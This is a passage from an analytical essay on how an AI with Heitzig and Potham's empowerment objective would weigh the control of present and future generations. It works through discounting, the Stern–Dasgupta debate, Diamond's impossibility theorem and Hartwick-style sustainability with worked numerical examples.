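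According to *The case for strong longtermism*, humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. If control were divided equally among the generations in that time, the first would lose 13 bits of control. It would lose 25 bits if humanity lasted a billion years, or about 40 million generations. Equal division looks fair when a few generations share a resource, but it leaves each with very little when millions do.

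When there is too little to go round, the formula stops recommending equal shares, so equal weight does not guarantee anyone a share. Power in the published measure never falls below 0 bits, so someone with one unit can reach one goal, and so can someone with nothing. If 100 units are split equally among 400 generations, each gets a quarter of a unit and has 0 bits. The AI does better by giving two units each to 50 generations, who then have 1 bit each, and nothing to the other 350. When $\gamma=1$, it doesn't matter which 50 generations these are, but with even a slight discount they are the first 50.

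Much of what people inherit can grow, though, and growth changes the result a great deal. Let whatever a generation leaves grow by a factor $R$ before the next one arrives. A yearly return of 2% makes $R=1.02^{25}=1.64$. A unit used by generation $i$ now costs only $1/R^{\,i-1}$ units of the original stock, and the same balancing argument gives

$$\frac{x_{i+1}}{x_i}=(\gamma R)^{1/(1+\eta)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x_1}{K}=1-\gamma^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}R^{-\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}}$$

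The second formula applies to a very long line of generations, and only if the share is positive. With $\eta=1$ and no discount, the first generation uses $1-1/\sqrt{1.64}$, or about 22% of the stock, and has 2.2 bits less than if it had used everything. The length of the line no longer matters much, since the first of only ten generations would use 24%.

A generation could use 39% and still hand on a stock as large as the one it received. If that 39% is its income, the rest of the table follows:

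| $\eta$ | Share of stock the first generation uses | Share of income it saves | Rise in use from one generation to the next | Bits lost compared with using everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 89% | 57% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 31% | 21% | 13% | 1.7 |

Equal weight doesn't produce equal power in these figures, which are not Heitzig and Potham's own. With $\eta=1$, a generation living 500 years after the first can reach about 140 times as many goals. The AI makes the first generation save 44% of its income for people who will be far better off, because a unit left in the stock will do much more by the time they use it.

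### Dasgupta's objection to the Stern Review

Economists met this problem long before anyone thought of AI that empowers people. Ramsey derived a rule for how much a nation should save if it never discounts the future. Its rate of saving, multiplied by the enjoyment that an extra pound of spending would add now, should equal the gap between its present rate of enjoyment and the highest rate it could ever obtain, which he called Bliss. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 puts its enjoyment at 3 on a scale where Bliss is 8, and an extra pound of spending would add 1/60, so 300 times 1/60 equals the gap of 5. He admitted that the rule requires much more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

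In 2006 the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, adopted a pure time preference of 0.1% a year. Its central case also set eta, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, to 1. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), the economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that with these values the current generation should save 97.5% of its income in an economy with no uncertainty and a 4% return on investment. He called this figure "patently absurd"; Britain was saving about 15%. In such an economy the best saving rate is the return minus the time preference, divided by eta times the return, or $(4-0.1)/(1\times4)$.

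Dasgupta had little problem with a time preference of 0.1%, which is nearly impartial between generations. He instead faulted eta, because a value of 1 reflects little concern about inequality between people. The parameter $\eta$ plays a similar role in the empowerment measure. For one person per generation whose options are proportional to their resources, the economists' eta equals $1+\eta$. An economists' eta of 1 therefore corresponds to $\eta=0$, where the AI simply adds up bits over time. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow that sum, though they choose a positive $\eta$. With $\eta=1$, which corresponds to an economists' eta of 2, Dasgupta's economy would save 49% instead of the 97.5% it saves with $\eta=0$.

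Yet a higher $\eta$ doesn't always favour the present. As Dasgupta points out, it could justify either more spending on the climate or less, depending on whether the danger of catastrophe outweighs expected growth. In the stock example, if the stock shrinks by 1% a year instead of growing, later generations are poorer, and the first of ten generations uses 5.3% of it with $\eta=1$ but 3.7% with $\eta=3$. So a designer can't rely on a higher $\eta$ to protect the living from heavy saving, because in a declining world it would make them save more.

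Other economists doubted the 97.5% itself. *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* (Smith, 2009) traces it to the assumption that each extra unit of capital yields as much as the one before. In the standard growth model, each extra unit yields less, so further saving eventually stops being worthwhile. The long-run saving rate in that model cannot exceed capital's share of output, about 30%, even with almost no time preference. Smith also tested the Review's parameters in DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy, and saving never rose above 32%. The highest rate was 26% with an eta of 2, which Nicholas Stern later said he would have chosen with hindsight.

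The 2% example relies on the same assumption as Dasgupta's, so it probably exaggerates what an equal-weight AI would ask of a real economy. In an endnote, Smith mentions a stricter standard from the economist Kenneth Arrow, under which a low time preference is acceptable only if it leads to tolerable saving under any physically possible technology. That seems excessive for a finance ministry, which can see that returns diminish in its own economy. It is more reasonable for an AI that may run for a very long time, since its designer cannot know what returns people will face in 200 years.

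*Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2007 defence of the Review, argues that many critics, including Dasgupta, misunderstood the role of formal, highly aggregated models. An economist can treat a model as one piece of evidence and ignore an absurd answer. An AI that takes the model's score as its objective has no other basis for rejecting that answer, though a soft choice rule would still give lower-scoring actions some chance.

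Impartiality between generations still has large effects where saving rates look sensible. Nordhaus's DICE model put the damage from a ton of carbon at about \$13 when he used a time preference that started at 3% a year. Dasgupta reports that the same model gave about \$150 with the Review's 0.1%.

### How far the measure protects a last choice

Saving 44% of one's income is a burden, but it leaves a person with choices. Losing all choices is worse, and at $\xi=1$ Heitzig and Potham's safeguard rules out cutting somebody from 1 bit to 0, no matter how much one other person would gain.

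The safeguard fails once there are two other people. The victim's term in the sum rises from 1/2 to 1. If the two others go from 1 bit to $b$ bits, their terms fall by a total of $2\,(1/2-2^{-b})$, which is more than 1/2 when $b$ is above 2. The AI would therefore take away one person's last choice so that two others could each reach five goals instead of two.

The safeguard holds against $n$ others only if $\xi$ is at least $\log_2(n+1)$, which is about 33 for eight billion people and about 47 for 100 trillion. A similar requirement applies between generations. When each generation is one person, the product $\xi\eta$ replaces $\xi$, and protecting the first generation's last choice against 399 later generations requires a product of at least 8.6. The grid experiment used 1.1, which protects that choice against only one later generation.

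At $\xi=1$ the AI sacrifices people too easily, but raising $\xi$ to 33 would make it ignore almost everyone except the worst off. Suppose one person has 0 bits and eight billion people have 1 bit each. Lifting that one person to 0.12 bits would then count for more than giving all the others unlimited power.

Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights, and a right in the ordinary sense does not lapse when enough other people stand to gain. No finite $\xi$ would protect such a right against the gains of an endless line of later people, so a designer who wants that protection would do better to write the right as a limit on what the AI may do.

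### Time without end

If the generations never end, giving them equal weight can leave the AI unable to recognize the better plan, even when nobody makes a sacrifice. Suppose every generation can reach four goals under one plan and eight under another. The second plan is better for everybody, but without a discount both sums are infinite, so $L$ is minus infinity for both and the AI cannot rank one above the other.

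Adjusting the formula will not remove the problem, because Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no ranking of endless futures can meet three modest demands at once. First, swapping the positions of two generations must not change a future's rank. Second, a future must rank higher if one generation gains and nobody loses. Third, futures that differ only minutely for every generation must have nearly the same rank.

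A single list of generations shows the conflict. Suppose it contains every fractional level of power between 0 and 1 bit, and the first generation has 0. Raising the first generation to 1 bit and leaving everybody else alone is an improvement by the second demand. The original list also contains 100 later generations with 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 bit. Suppose instead that the first generation takes the level of the one with 1 bit, that one takes 0.99, and so on down to the one with 0.01, which takes 0. People have only exchanged positions, so the reshuffled list is exactly as good as the original. It differs from the improved list only in that those 100 generations each have 0.01 bits less. With a million generations, the difference shrinks to a millionth of a bit each. Reshuffled lists can therefore come as close as one likes to the improved list while being exactly as good as the original,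 so a ranking without jumps cannot place the improved list higher.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can meet the remaining demands even if the third is dropped. Their result holds even if each generation can have only 0 bits or 1 bit. One way to prove this starts by labeling each generation with its own fraction between 0 and 1, using every such fraction. For any number $r$ between 0 and 1, plan $r$ gives 1 bit to every generation whose label is below $r$, and plan $r^+$ does the same but also helps one more generation. Plan $r^+$ must score higher than plan $r$, which leaves a gap between the two scores. For any larger number $s$, plan $s$ must score higher than plan $r^+$. This is because plan $s$ helps infinitely many generations that plan $r$ leaves out, so swapping the extra generation in plan $r^+$ with one of these, if necessary, makes plan $s$ better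 for some and worse for none. The gaps for different numbers therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer.

Any numerical score for endless futures must therefore give up either equal treatment of generations or sensitivity to gains. A discounted sum is sensitive to gains but gives later generations less weight. The undiscounted version of Heitzig and Potham's measure treats generations equally but misses gains, as with the plans for four and eight goals.

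Ramsey partly avoided this problem by adding up how far each moment falls short of Bliss, a total that can be finite if a nation approaches Bliss fast enough. The empowerment measure is similar, because the term $2^{-\eta P}$ measures how far people fall short of unlimited power. In the growing-stock example, the terms shrink quickly enough for the sum to stay finite without a discount. If power levels off instead, the sum is infinite.

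Plans can also be ranked without scores. Under the overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, one plan beats another if its running total moves ahead at some date and stays ahead. This ranks eight goals above four and treats generations alike, but it cannot rank two plans that keep exchanging the lead. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that some complete rankings treat generations equally and count every gain. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write one down explicitly, so an AI could not compute with it.

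Many economists deny that the line of generations is endless. Heitzig and Potham assume a finite model, so the theorems do not apply to their AI as it stands. A risk of extinction has a similar effect without any preference for the present, because distant people may never live and so count less in expectation, though each counts fully if they do. Schmidt and Barrett note that the economist Tyler Cowen puts the yearly risk high enough that we should mainly consider people in the next few thousand years. Without such a risk, a fixed stock cannot be divided equally among endless generations, but even a risk of 0.1% a year would allow the first generation to use 1.2% of it. The AI would have to treat the risk as fixed, because otherwise it could improve its score by bringing extinction nearer.

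In a 1996 paper on sustainable development, Graciela Chichilnisky gave up equal treatment of generations but kept a guarantee for the far future. She required that neither the present nor the future be a dictator, meaning that a ranking must not depend only on what happens before some date, however late, or only on what happens in the long run. The rankings she derived add a discounted sum to a term for the level that people reach in the long run. Exchanging the first generation with the fortieth still changes the score, but discounting does not reduce the weight of the long-run term.

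Her solution can leave an AI without a best plan. Suppose people have overfished a lake, and each generation that leaves it in that state has 2 bits of control. One generation can let the fish recover, which leaves it with 0 bits and gives every later generation 3. Suppose also that the AI adds up bits with a discount factor of 0.98 a year, or 0.60 per generation. Postponing the recovery by one generation gives 2 bits to the generation that would have had none and takes 3 bits from the next, which count as 1.8. The long-run level is 3 whenever the recovery comes, so each postponement raises the total score. But if the recovery never comes, the long-run level is only 2. An AI that followed the ranking one generation at a time would therefore never let the lake recover, and would end up with a lower score than if it had let the fish recover at some late date.

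## The view that later control counts at a discount

Many governments count a future pound for less than a present one when they weigh the costs and benefits of a dam or a railway. Economists often justify this with the Ramsey formula, which adds together two reasons for discounting. Only one of them could justify discounting later people's control.

### The Ramsey rule

The rule gives the yearly rate at which to discount money:

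$$r=\delta+e\,g$$

Here $g$ is the yearly growth in spending per person, and $e$ is the economists' eta, the parameter that Dasgupta criticized. The product $e\,g$ is the *wealth effect*. If $e$ is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. The other term, $\delta$, is pure time preference, which gives later well-being less weight solely because it comes later.

With growth of 1.3% a year, the Stern Review's values for $e$ and $\delta$ give a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a long-run rate of 4.5%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) treats these two rates as the ends of the debate. To prevent £1,000 of damage in a century, it is worth paying up to £249 now at Stern's rate and up to £12 at Nordhaus's.

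An empowerment objective already has its own wealth effect. In the fixed-stock example, ten more units give 1 bit to a person who has ten and 0.14 bits to a person who has 100, and $\eta$ also reduces the weight on the richer person's bits. Suppose the number of goals people can reach grows by 1.7% a year, the average growth in spending expected by the economists Drupp and colleagues surveyed. With $\eta=1$ and no discount factor, the AI would value a unit of resources 3.4% less for each year it is delayed, and a bit 1.7% less.

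For the AI, though, the growth that matters is growth in control. People can get richer while losing options that money can't buy back, and if their control shrinks, the wealth effect reverses and later bits count for more. Some of the economists raised a similar worry about environmental scarcity, and Drupp and colleagues found that these economists recommended rates 0.97 percentage points lower. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* examines pure time preference and the growth argument separately, and concludes that over such long periods a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for either. For control, then, $\gamma_r$ can properly stand only for pure time preference.

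### Reasons to give later people less weight

The Stern Review accepted only one reason for pure time preference, that humanity may die out before later people are born. Its rate of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. One economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey suggested "0.2% or so" for catastrophic risk, which implies an 18% chance over a century.

These rates are very low, which is a problem for an AI designer. Heitzig and Potham's factor of 0.99, if applied yearly, would be justified only if humanity had a 63% chance of going extinct within a century. A yearly factor of 0.9 would require humanity's chance of surviving that long to be one in 38,000.

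Parfit objected that a discount for extinction risk is a discount for improbability, which happens to grow with time, and should be called that. If the AI's model of the world already includes the risk, a further discount would count it twice. The best argument for putting the risk into $\gamma_r$ instead of the model is that the AI cannot change $\gamma_r$, which removes the incentive to hasten extinction.

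Arrow gave a different defence in his 1999 essay *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming*. He argued that treating all generations equally would require unacceptably high saving, and that morality does not require people to treat themselves as just one among everybody who will ever live. A generation may therefore favour itself, and it should expect its successors to do the same.

Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, develops a related idea he calls "discounting for kinship". People may care more about their children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise care more about the next one than about distant ones.

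Parfit raised two objections to justifying a discount rate by partiality. First, partiality towards relatives levels off, since a fifth cousin matters hardly more than a stranger but a stranger still matters, whereas a constant discount rate shrinks the weight of later people towards zero. Second, partiality justifies helping some people over others better than it justifies harming them. A man may pay for his own daughter's schooling and not a stranger's, but he may not dump his waste in the stranger's well to spare his daughter's. Mogensen responds to these objections, then points out apparent limits of his own approach, which he argues largely disappear for decisions that concern the global community as a whole.

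If kinship means shared descent, a simple count (not Mogensen's) suggests that it gives an AI serving everybody alive no reason to discount later people's control. A woman passes on half of her genes to a child, a quarter to a grandchild and an eighth to a great-grandchild, so her own tie weakens with each generation. But the great-grandchild has eight great-grandparents, each with a tie of one eighth. If the AI adds up the ties of all the living, the total is 1 for every future person, however distant. Partiality could instead rest on shared projects or a shared culture, which would fade over time, though at no obvious yearly rate.

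Parfit's point about harm is harder to answer. The empowerment measure doesn't distinguish taking an option away from failing to provide one, so $\gamma_r$ discounts a poisoned river in 2150 exactly as it discounts a bridge nobody built. For this reason, one philosopher in a later survey gave a pure rate of time preference of zero for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5% for everything else. An AI could apply both rates only if its designer took harm out of the sum and handled it with a separate rule.

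Arrow's worry about excessive saving doesn't require a discount either, because a designer could cap the sacrifice the AI may demand of any one generation. A discount is less precise than a cap, because it gives later people's control less weight even when helping them would take nothing from the living.

The last defence of discounting is that it keeps the sum over an endless future finite. But this gives no reason to think later people matter less, and any yearly factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. At 0.999999 a year, people a century away have a weight of 0.9999, and the weight takes about 693,000 years to fall by half.

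### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues searched 103 leading economics journals for everyone who had published on social discounting since 2000 and found 627 potential experts. In 2014 they asked these experts what discount rate an international organization should use for public projects with effects beyond 100 years, and what value they would give each term of the Ramsey rule. Of the 627, 185 gave numerical answers. A follow-up with a random group of those who did not respond found no sign that their recommended rates differed from the respondents'.

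The economists came close to agreeing on the money rate. Their recommendations ranged from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, and 77% said they would be comfortable with 2%. They agreed much less on pure time preference. The most common answer was 0, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, and one respondent gave 8%. Most of the economists did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their money rate. The values respondents gave for the rule's terms implied an average rate of 3.5%, while the average rate they recommended was 2.3%, and the two figures matched for only 36 respondents. Many explained the gap by uncertainty about growth or by the scarcity of goods that aren't sold in markets.

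Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting, but found only 46. Of these, 29 replied, 15 gave any numbers, and 14 gave a pure time preference, so the medians come from very few people. Many disliked reducing the matter to a few parameters. All but one of those who gave a range for the money rate accepted 2%, but the philosophers' median pure time preference was 0.075%, far below the economists' 0.5%, and their median $e$ was higher, at 1.25 against 1.

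At 1.7% economic growth, these differences cancel out, and both pairs of medians give a money rate of 2.2%. Nesje and colleagues ran both pairs through an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model and got nearly identical climate policies, with warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century.

The agreement disappears in the stock example because nothing there grows. If the AI's parameters are set to the economists' medians ($e=1+\eta$, as before), the first generation uses 12% of the stock. With the philosophers' medians, it uses 1.5%. Neither survey reports these shares, which follow from the published formula. The popular figure of 2% is therefore no guide for $\gamma_r$. The relevant answers are about pure time preference, where the experts disagree most, and even there the experts were thinking of money and well-being, not control.

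### Rates that fall with time

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if nobody knows the right discount rate, the rate used should fall with time. He asked more than 2,000 economists for a rate to use on climate change, received answers from −3% to 27%, and averaged the weights that those rates implied instead of the rates themselves. Suppose a designer thinks that yearly discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are equally likely to be right. The average weight is 0.42 after a century and 0.12 after a millennium, which is equivalent to a constant yearly factor of 0.991 over the century and 0.998 over the millennium. The equivalent factor rises toward 0.999 because the weights from the two lower factors shrink to almost nothing.

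Averaging experts' discount rates is controversial. Drupp and colleagues cite work by Freeman and Groom showing that the right way to combine the rates depends on whether the experts disagree about forecasts or about values. Disagreement about growth is partly about forecasts, but disagreement about how much the control of people in 2200 matters is almost entirely about values. Anyone who averages those weights is compromising between moral views and has to defend that compromise.

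A falling rate can also make the AI abandon its own plans. Suppose it has 16 units to divide among three generations, with $\eta=1$, and gives full weight to whichever generation is alive and a quarter to each later one. This is partiality with a floor, of the kind that Parfit's remark about strangers suggests. The AI plans to give the generations 8, 4 and 4 units. When the second generation arrives, it has full weight, so the AI divides the remaining 8 units into 5.3 and 2.7. The third generation loses a third of what the original plan gave it, although nobody has learned anything new. Arrow had this game in mind. If the AI foresees the change, it saves 8.2 units for the later generations instead of 8, but the third still ends up with 2.7. The third generation would get 4 only if the AI could bind itself to the original plan.

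A constant discount factor avoids such reversals, and Heitzig and Potham derive one from their Prefix Independence axiom. The axiom requires that adding the same opening moment to two courses of events never changes which one ranks higher. Each moment's weight must then be a fixed multiple of the one before, which rules out both Weitzman's falling rates and a floor.

### The impatience axiom and the far future

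Prefix Independence leaves open whether the multiple is above or below 1, and the Impatience axiom settles that. Impatience compares only the present moment with the next, but Prefix Independence extends the comparison to any later pair of neighbouring moments. If people in 2300 will have 1 bit and people in 2301 will have 3 bits, the AI must prefer to swap the two amounts. Of the defences above, only the risk of extinction gives a reason for that preference, and only to the extent that the AI's model leaves the risk out.

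The axiom allows any discount factor below 1, however close to 1, so the harm depends on the factor a designer picks. This table shows the fixed-stock example for an endless line of generations with $\eta=1$. The last column assumes a stock of 4,000 units and applies the rule that power never falls below 0 bits.

| Yearly factor | Weight after 100 years | First generation's share | Share of the generation that starts a century later | Time until the AI leaves later people nothing |
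|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 73% | 0.4% | 150 years |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 12% | 7.1% | 1,100 years |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 1.2% | 1.2% | about 6,500 years |

Aversion to inequality over time considerably reduces the effect of the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, people a century away have a weight of 0.00003, but their share is about half a percent of the first generation's, because with $\eta=1$ shares follow the square root of the weights. Even so, Heitzig and Potham's expectation that their AI would manage resources "fairly and sustainably" is hard to reconcile with the first row.

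Heitzig and Potham's claim that their policy discourages disempowerment even in the far future rests on the point that a delay shifts every action's score equally. In their axioms, a delay means that everybody takes equally longer to reach every goal. A harm that simply comes later is a different case. For $\rho=1$, their measure satisfies

$$2^{-L(s)}=2^{-\eta P(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')}$$

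Each step of waiting multiplies the score of everything that follows by $\gamma_r$ and adds a term for people's power during that step. If two plans differ only after the wait, the added term is the same for both, so it brings their scores proportionally closer. Their relative difference would stay the same only if people had unlimited power during the wait.

A numerical case shows how much of it survives. Under a safe plan, one person at a time can reach four goals in every year to come. Under a reckless plan, they can do the same until some date and only one goal from then on. With $\eta=1$, the reckless plan's discounted sum is larger by a factor of $1+3\gamma_r^{D}$, where $D$ is the number of years until the loss. Heitzig and Potham's soft choice rule turns this into probabilities. If their parameter $\beta_r$, which sets how strongly the AI favours the better score, is 5, the AI picks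 the safe plan this often:

| Yearly factor | Loss after 25 years | Loss after 100 years | Loss after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 98% | 52% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the claim holds up well for a century but has mostly failed after five centuries. At 0.9, the AI is about as likely to accept as to avoid a permanent loss that begins in 100 years. A higher $\beta_r$ would make it more likely to avoid the loss, but only if the reckless plan offers the living nothing. At 0.9, giving the living a fifth goal in the first year alone counts about 250 times as much as the whole loss.

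An AI that discounts later control at a constant rate would give little weight to a distant loss of control, but would take the same loss seriously once it was close. The discount therefore does the most damage where somebody has to act early to prevent a late harm.

Discounting also weakens the limit that Heitzig and Potham propose for an AI with other work to do. Under this limit, the AI may not make the long run worse than a continuation of the present. Suppose people can reach four goals today, and a plan would let them reach five until some date and only one forever after. With $\eta=1$, the limit permits the plan if the date is at least 27 years away at a yearly discount factor of 0.9, 276 years at 0.99 and 2,772 years at 0.999. At any factor below 1, the limit permits a permanent collapse if it comes late enough.

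### A short horizon as a hidden discount

A designer who rejects all of this and sets $\gamma_r=1$ may still end up with an AI that discounts, because of its planning horizon.

Suppose the AI looks 100 years ahead, which is four generations, and counts them equally. It gives the first generation a quarter of the stock. When the second generation arrives, the AI again looks 100 years ahead and gives that generation a quarter of what is left, or 19% of the original stock. The third gets 14%, and each later share is three quarters of the one before. An AI that planned for an endless line of generations with a yearly discount factor of 0.989 would divide the stock in the same way. The 100-year horizon therefore has the same effect as a pure time preference of about 1.2% a year, which is close to the economists' mean, although nobody chose that rate.

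With $\eta=1$, the hidden yearly rate is roughly 2 divided by the horizon in years. A horizon of 1,000 years works like a rate of 0.2%, and matching the Stern Review's 0.1% takes about 2,000 years. No model of the world is reliable over such a long period. A horizon of a few hundred steps is far too short if each step is a day.

The measure also ignores whether the final state is permanent. When a run of events reaches that state, the measure adds one last term for it and stops, so a lake that is dead at the end counts as dead for a single step, even if it would stay dead for ever. Dividing the last term by $1-\gamma_r$ would fix this by counting the final state as if it went on indefinitely, as Heitzig and Potham's limit does for the present. At $\gamma_r=0.99$ the final state would count 100 times. At $\gamma_r=1$ it would count infinitely many times and outweigh everything before it, so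 an AI that gives every generation equal weight cannot use this fix.

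## The view that each generation must leave undiminished capacity

An AI that gives future people's control equal weight, or discounts it, will take control from one generation whenever another stands to gain enough. A third view instead lets each generation use what it inherits as it likes, as long as it leaves the next one at least as much capacity. Capacity means the resources, capital, knowledge and institutions that people can use to pursue their goals.

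In the growing-stock example, the duty to leave undiminished capacity lets a generation use 39% of the stock, which leaves that generation with 1.4 bits less than if it had used everything. The equal-weight AI with $\eta=1$ allowed it only 22%, so that later people would be richer, which this duty doesn't require. The duty also has no end date, whereas Rawls thought that people have a duty to save only until just institutions are secure.

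### From needs to opportunities

The idea entered politics through *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission chaired by Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland. The commission called development sustainable if it meets present needs without compromising "the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". *Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Gosseries 2008) calls this the most popular definition.

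In his 1991 lecture *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, the economist Robert Solow argued that the living owe later generations a general capacity to be as well off as people are today. They can't owe any particular thing, because they don't know what later people will want. On this view, a generation may burn oil or clear a forest if it leaves something equally useful in its place. Solow added that anyone who worries about poverty among people not yet born has to explain why they don't worry at least as much about poverty now.

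Solow's duty suits an AI that doesn't guess people's goals, because the duty doesn't require a forecast of what people in 2200 will want. The AI has to estimate only how many different things they will be able to do.

Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, contrasted a view based on opportunity with the usual economic view, which adds up the discounted well-being of each generation. Page observed that economists defend discounting as a condition of efficiency, not as an account of justice.

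The philosopher Brian Barry gives a moral argument for this view in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice* (1997). He argues that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they are not responsible for, and nobody chooses the century of their birth, so it is unjust to leave later generations a planet that offers fewer opportunities than people have now. He prefers opportunity to satisfied preferences as the measure because preferences adapt. People in 2150 who have never seen a clean river may not miss one, and an AI that tracked satisfied preferences would then record no loss. An AI with an empowerment objective would record one as long as "swim in a clean river" stays on its list of possible goals. But if a designer drew the list from language models and kept updating it from newer writing, that goal could drop off the list a generation or two after clean rivers were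 gone.

Barry wants later people to be able to live good lives as they themselves define them. That requires conditions that could support many ideas of a good life, including enough food, clean water, clothing, housing, health care and education. He also requires that nature not be wholly subordinate to consumer satisfaction, which no count of options captures. A world with a thousand more products and no forests could have more bits of empowerment than the present one and still fail Barry's test.

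In *Human Development and Economic Sustainability* (2000), Sudhir Anand and Amartya Sen derived obligations to future people from universalism, the principle that everybody has an equal claim to the means of a worthwhile life. They thought it would be perverse to apply this principle to the unborn and neglect the poor of today. Spending on poor people's health and schooling improves lives now and adds to what the next generation can do. Sen later objected that the Brundtland definition treats people only as having needs, when they also have values and can decide what to protect. He proposed to sustain, and where possible expand, people's freedoms without reducing the capability of later people to have similar or greater freedom. Sen's formulation comes closest of these to an empowerment objective, although he cared which freedoms people had as well as how many.

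### Whether machines can replace nature

Applied strictly to the fixed-stock example, the duty forbids any use of the stock, because using one unit leaves less. A generation can use up an exhaustible resource and meet its duty only if something else can take the resource's place.

Hartwick (1976), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, worked out how much a society must invest to make up for the resources it uses up. The rent on a barrel of oil is the part of its price that reflects scarcity and not the cost of pumping it up. Assuming that machines don't wear out, Hartwick showed that if a society uses its resources efficiently and invests exactly the rents, consumption per person stays constant. Economists call this Hartwick's rule. The rents from oil are invested in machines, and people live off what the machines and their own labour produce.

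How the rule works depends on a production function, a formula for output. In a simple version,

$$Y=M^{a}E^{\,b},\qquad a+b=1$$

where $M$ is the stock of machines, $E$ is the amount of the resource used each year, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of output that machines and the resource earn. Suppose that $a$ is 3/4 and $b$ is 1/4. Society invests a quarter of its output every year and consumes the rest. By the time the stock of machines has doubled, it can produce the same output with one eighth of the yearly resource use. Use falls so quickly that the total stays finite even over endless time, and a finite deposit lasts for ever. Now swap the shares. Doubling the machines then cuts resource use by only about a fifth, and the total grows without limit, so any constant level of consumption exhausts the deposit eventually. Solow had shown in 1974 that a lasting positive level of consumption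 exists in this model if $a$ is greater than $b$.

Supporters of weak and strong sustainability disagree about whether the real world resembles the first case. Supporters of weak sustainability want each generation to preserve the total value of its capital, whatever the mix. Supporters of strong sustainability reply that machines and nature are often useful only together. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Hartwick Rule*, borrow an analogy from Richard Norgaard: if a society lives by harvesting a forest, its successors gain more from trees left to grow than from a pile of saws. Solow himself made an exception for unique things such as Yosemite, which people want to keep for their own sake.

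A mistake about whether machines can replace forest can be hard to notice. Suppose an AI's model makes the number of reachable goals the square root of machines times forest, so that a generation with 8 units of each can reach 8 goals. If the AI halves the forest to 4 units and doubles the machines to 16, the model still gives 8 reachable goals, and the AI concludes that it has preserved capacity. But if machines and forest only work together, people can reach only as many goals as the scarcer of the two allows, which is 4, and adding more machines will not raise that number.

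The empowerment measure also treats goals as substitutable, which is a form of weak sustainability, whatever the physical model. Under Heitzig and Potham's Neutrality axiom, people who can no longer hear a nightingale but gain one equally reachable goal of any other kind have as much power as before. A designer who holds to strong sustainability would have to set minimum levels for certain stocks separately from the measure.

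Asheim and Buchholz show that a society can follow Hartwick's rule for a while, investing all its rents, even though it consumes more than it can sustain for ever. An AI that only checked each year whether investment covered the value of the resources people had used could therefore fail to detect this overconsumption. In the example above, with $a=3/4$, a society that consumes 10% more than the highest sustainable level follows the rule until its stock of machines has doubled. The resource then runs out, and production stops because the formula gives no output without it.

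They also prove the reverse: a society can invest less than its rents for a time and still be consuming at a level that could last for ever. This is possible because the present value of a barrel depends on what people in the distant future will consume, so nobody can tell from this year's accounts whether consumption is sustainable. In an economy with constant population and no technical progress from outside, keeping consumption constant for ever requires investment to match rents at every date. An AI with a good model of the world could trace the whole path instead of relying on one year's accounts, but its conclusion would still depend on how far its model assumes machines can replace nature.

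Solow still thought better accounts would help. In a lecture printed in the magazine Resources as *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, he complained that national income leaves out the wearing-out of capital. Two economies can have the same output even if one gets it by running down its machines and buildings. Heitzig and Potham's figure for present power, $P$, leaves out the same kind of loss, since it rises when people gain options by using up what their successors will need. Only the long-term measure, $L$, can reflect the later loss.

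### A floor in the AI's objective

Heitzig and Potham propose a limit that comes close to this duty. An AI with other work to do may not make the long run worse than a continuation of the present. The baseline is the discounted sum that would result from holding today's level of power forever. Low power makes the sum large, so a plan passes if its expected sum is no larger than the baseline.

Solow, Barry and Sen want every generation to have at least as much as the one before. The limit applies only to a discounted total, in which extra options for early generations can make up for a permanent loss later.

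Take one person per generation, with $\xi=\eta=\rho=1$ and a yearly discount factor of 0.99. People can reach 8 goals today. An irrigation scheme would let them reach 16 for five generations, or 125 years, by draining an aquifer. After that, people could reach only 4 goals for ever. Each year's term in the sum is 1 divided by the number of reachable goals, so holding today's level for ever gives an allowance of $100\times 1/8=12.5$. After 125 years a year counts for 0.28, and the scheme's sum is

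$$100\left(\frac{0.72}{16}+\frac{0.28}{4}\right)\approx 11.6$$

The scheme uses 93% of its allowance, so the AI may build it. Everybody born after the fifth generation will have half of today's options.

The AI applies the limit again at each later decision, and the required level changes with people's current power. A year into the scheme, people can reach 16 goals and the allowance has halved. If a desalination plant could replace the aquifer before it runs dry, the limit permits only actions that lead to such a replacement, so the AI has to prevent the fall. If nothing can replace the aquifer, the limit permits no action. Even turning off the pumps is ruled out, because it would return people to 8 goals and the required level is now 16. Heitzig and Potham warn that a related rule, under which long-term power must never decrease, may be impossible to satisfy. They do not say what the AI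 should do when it has no permissible action left.

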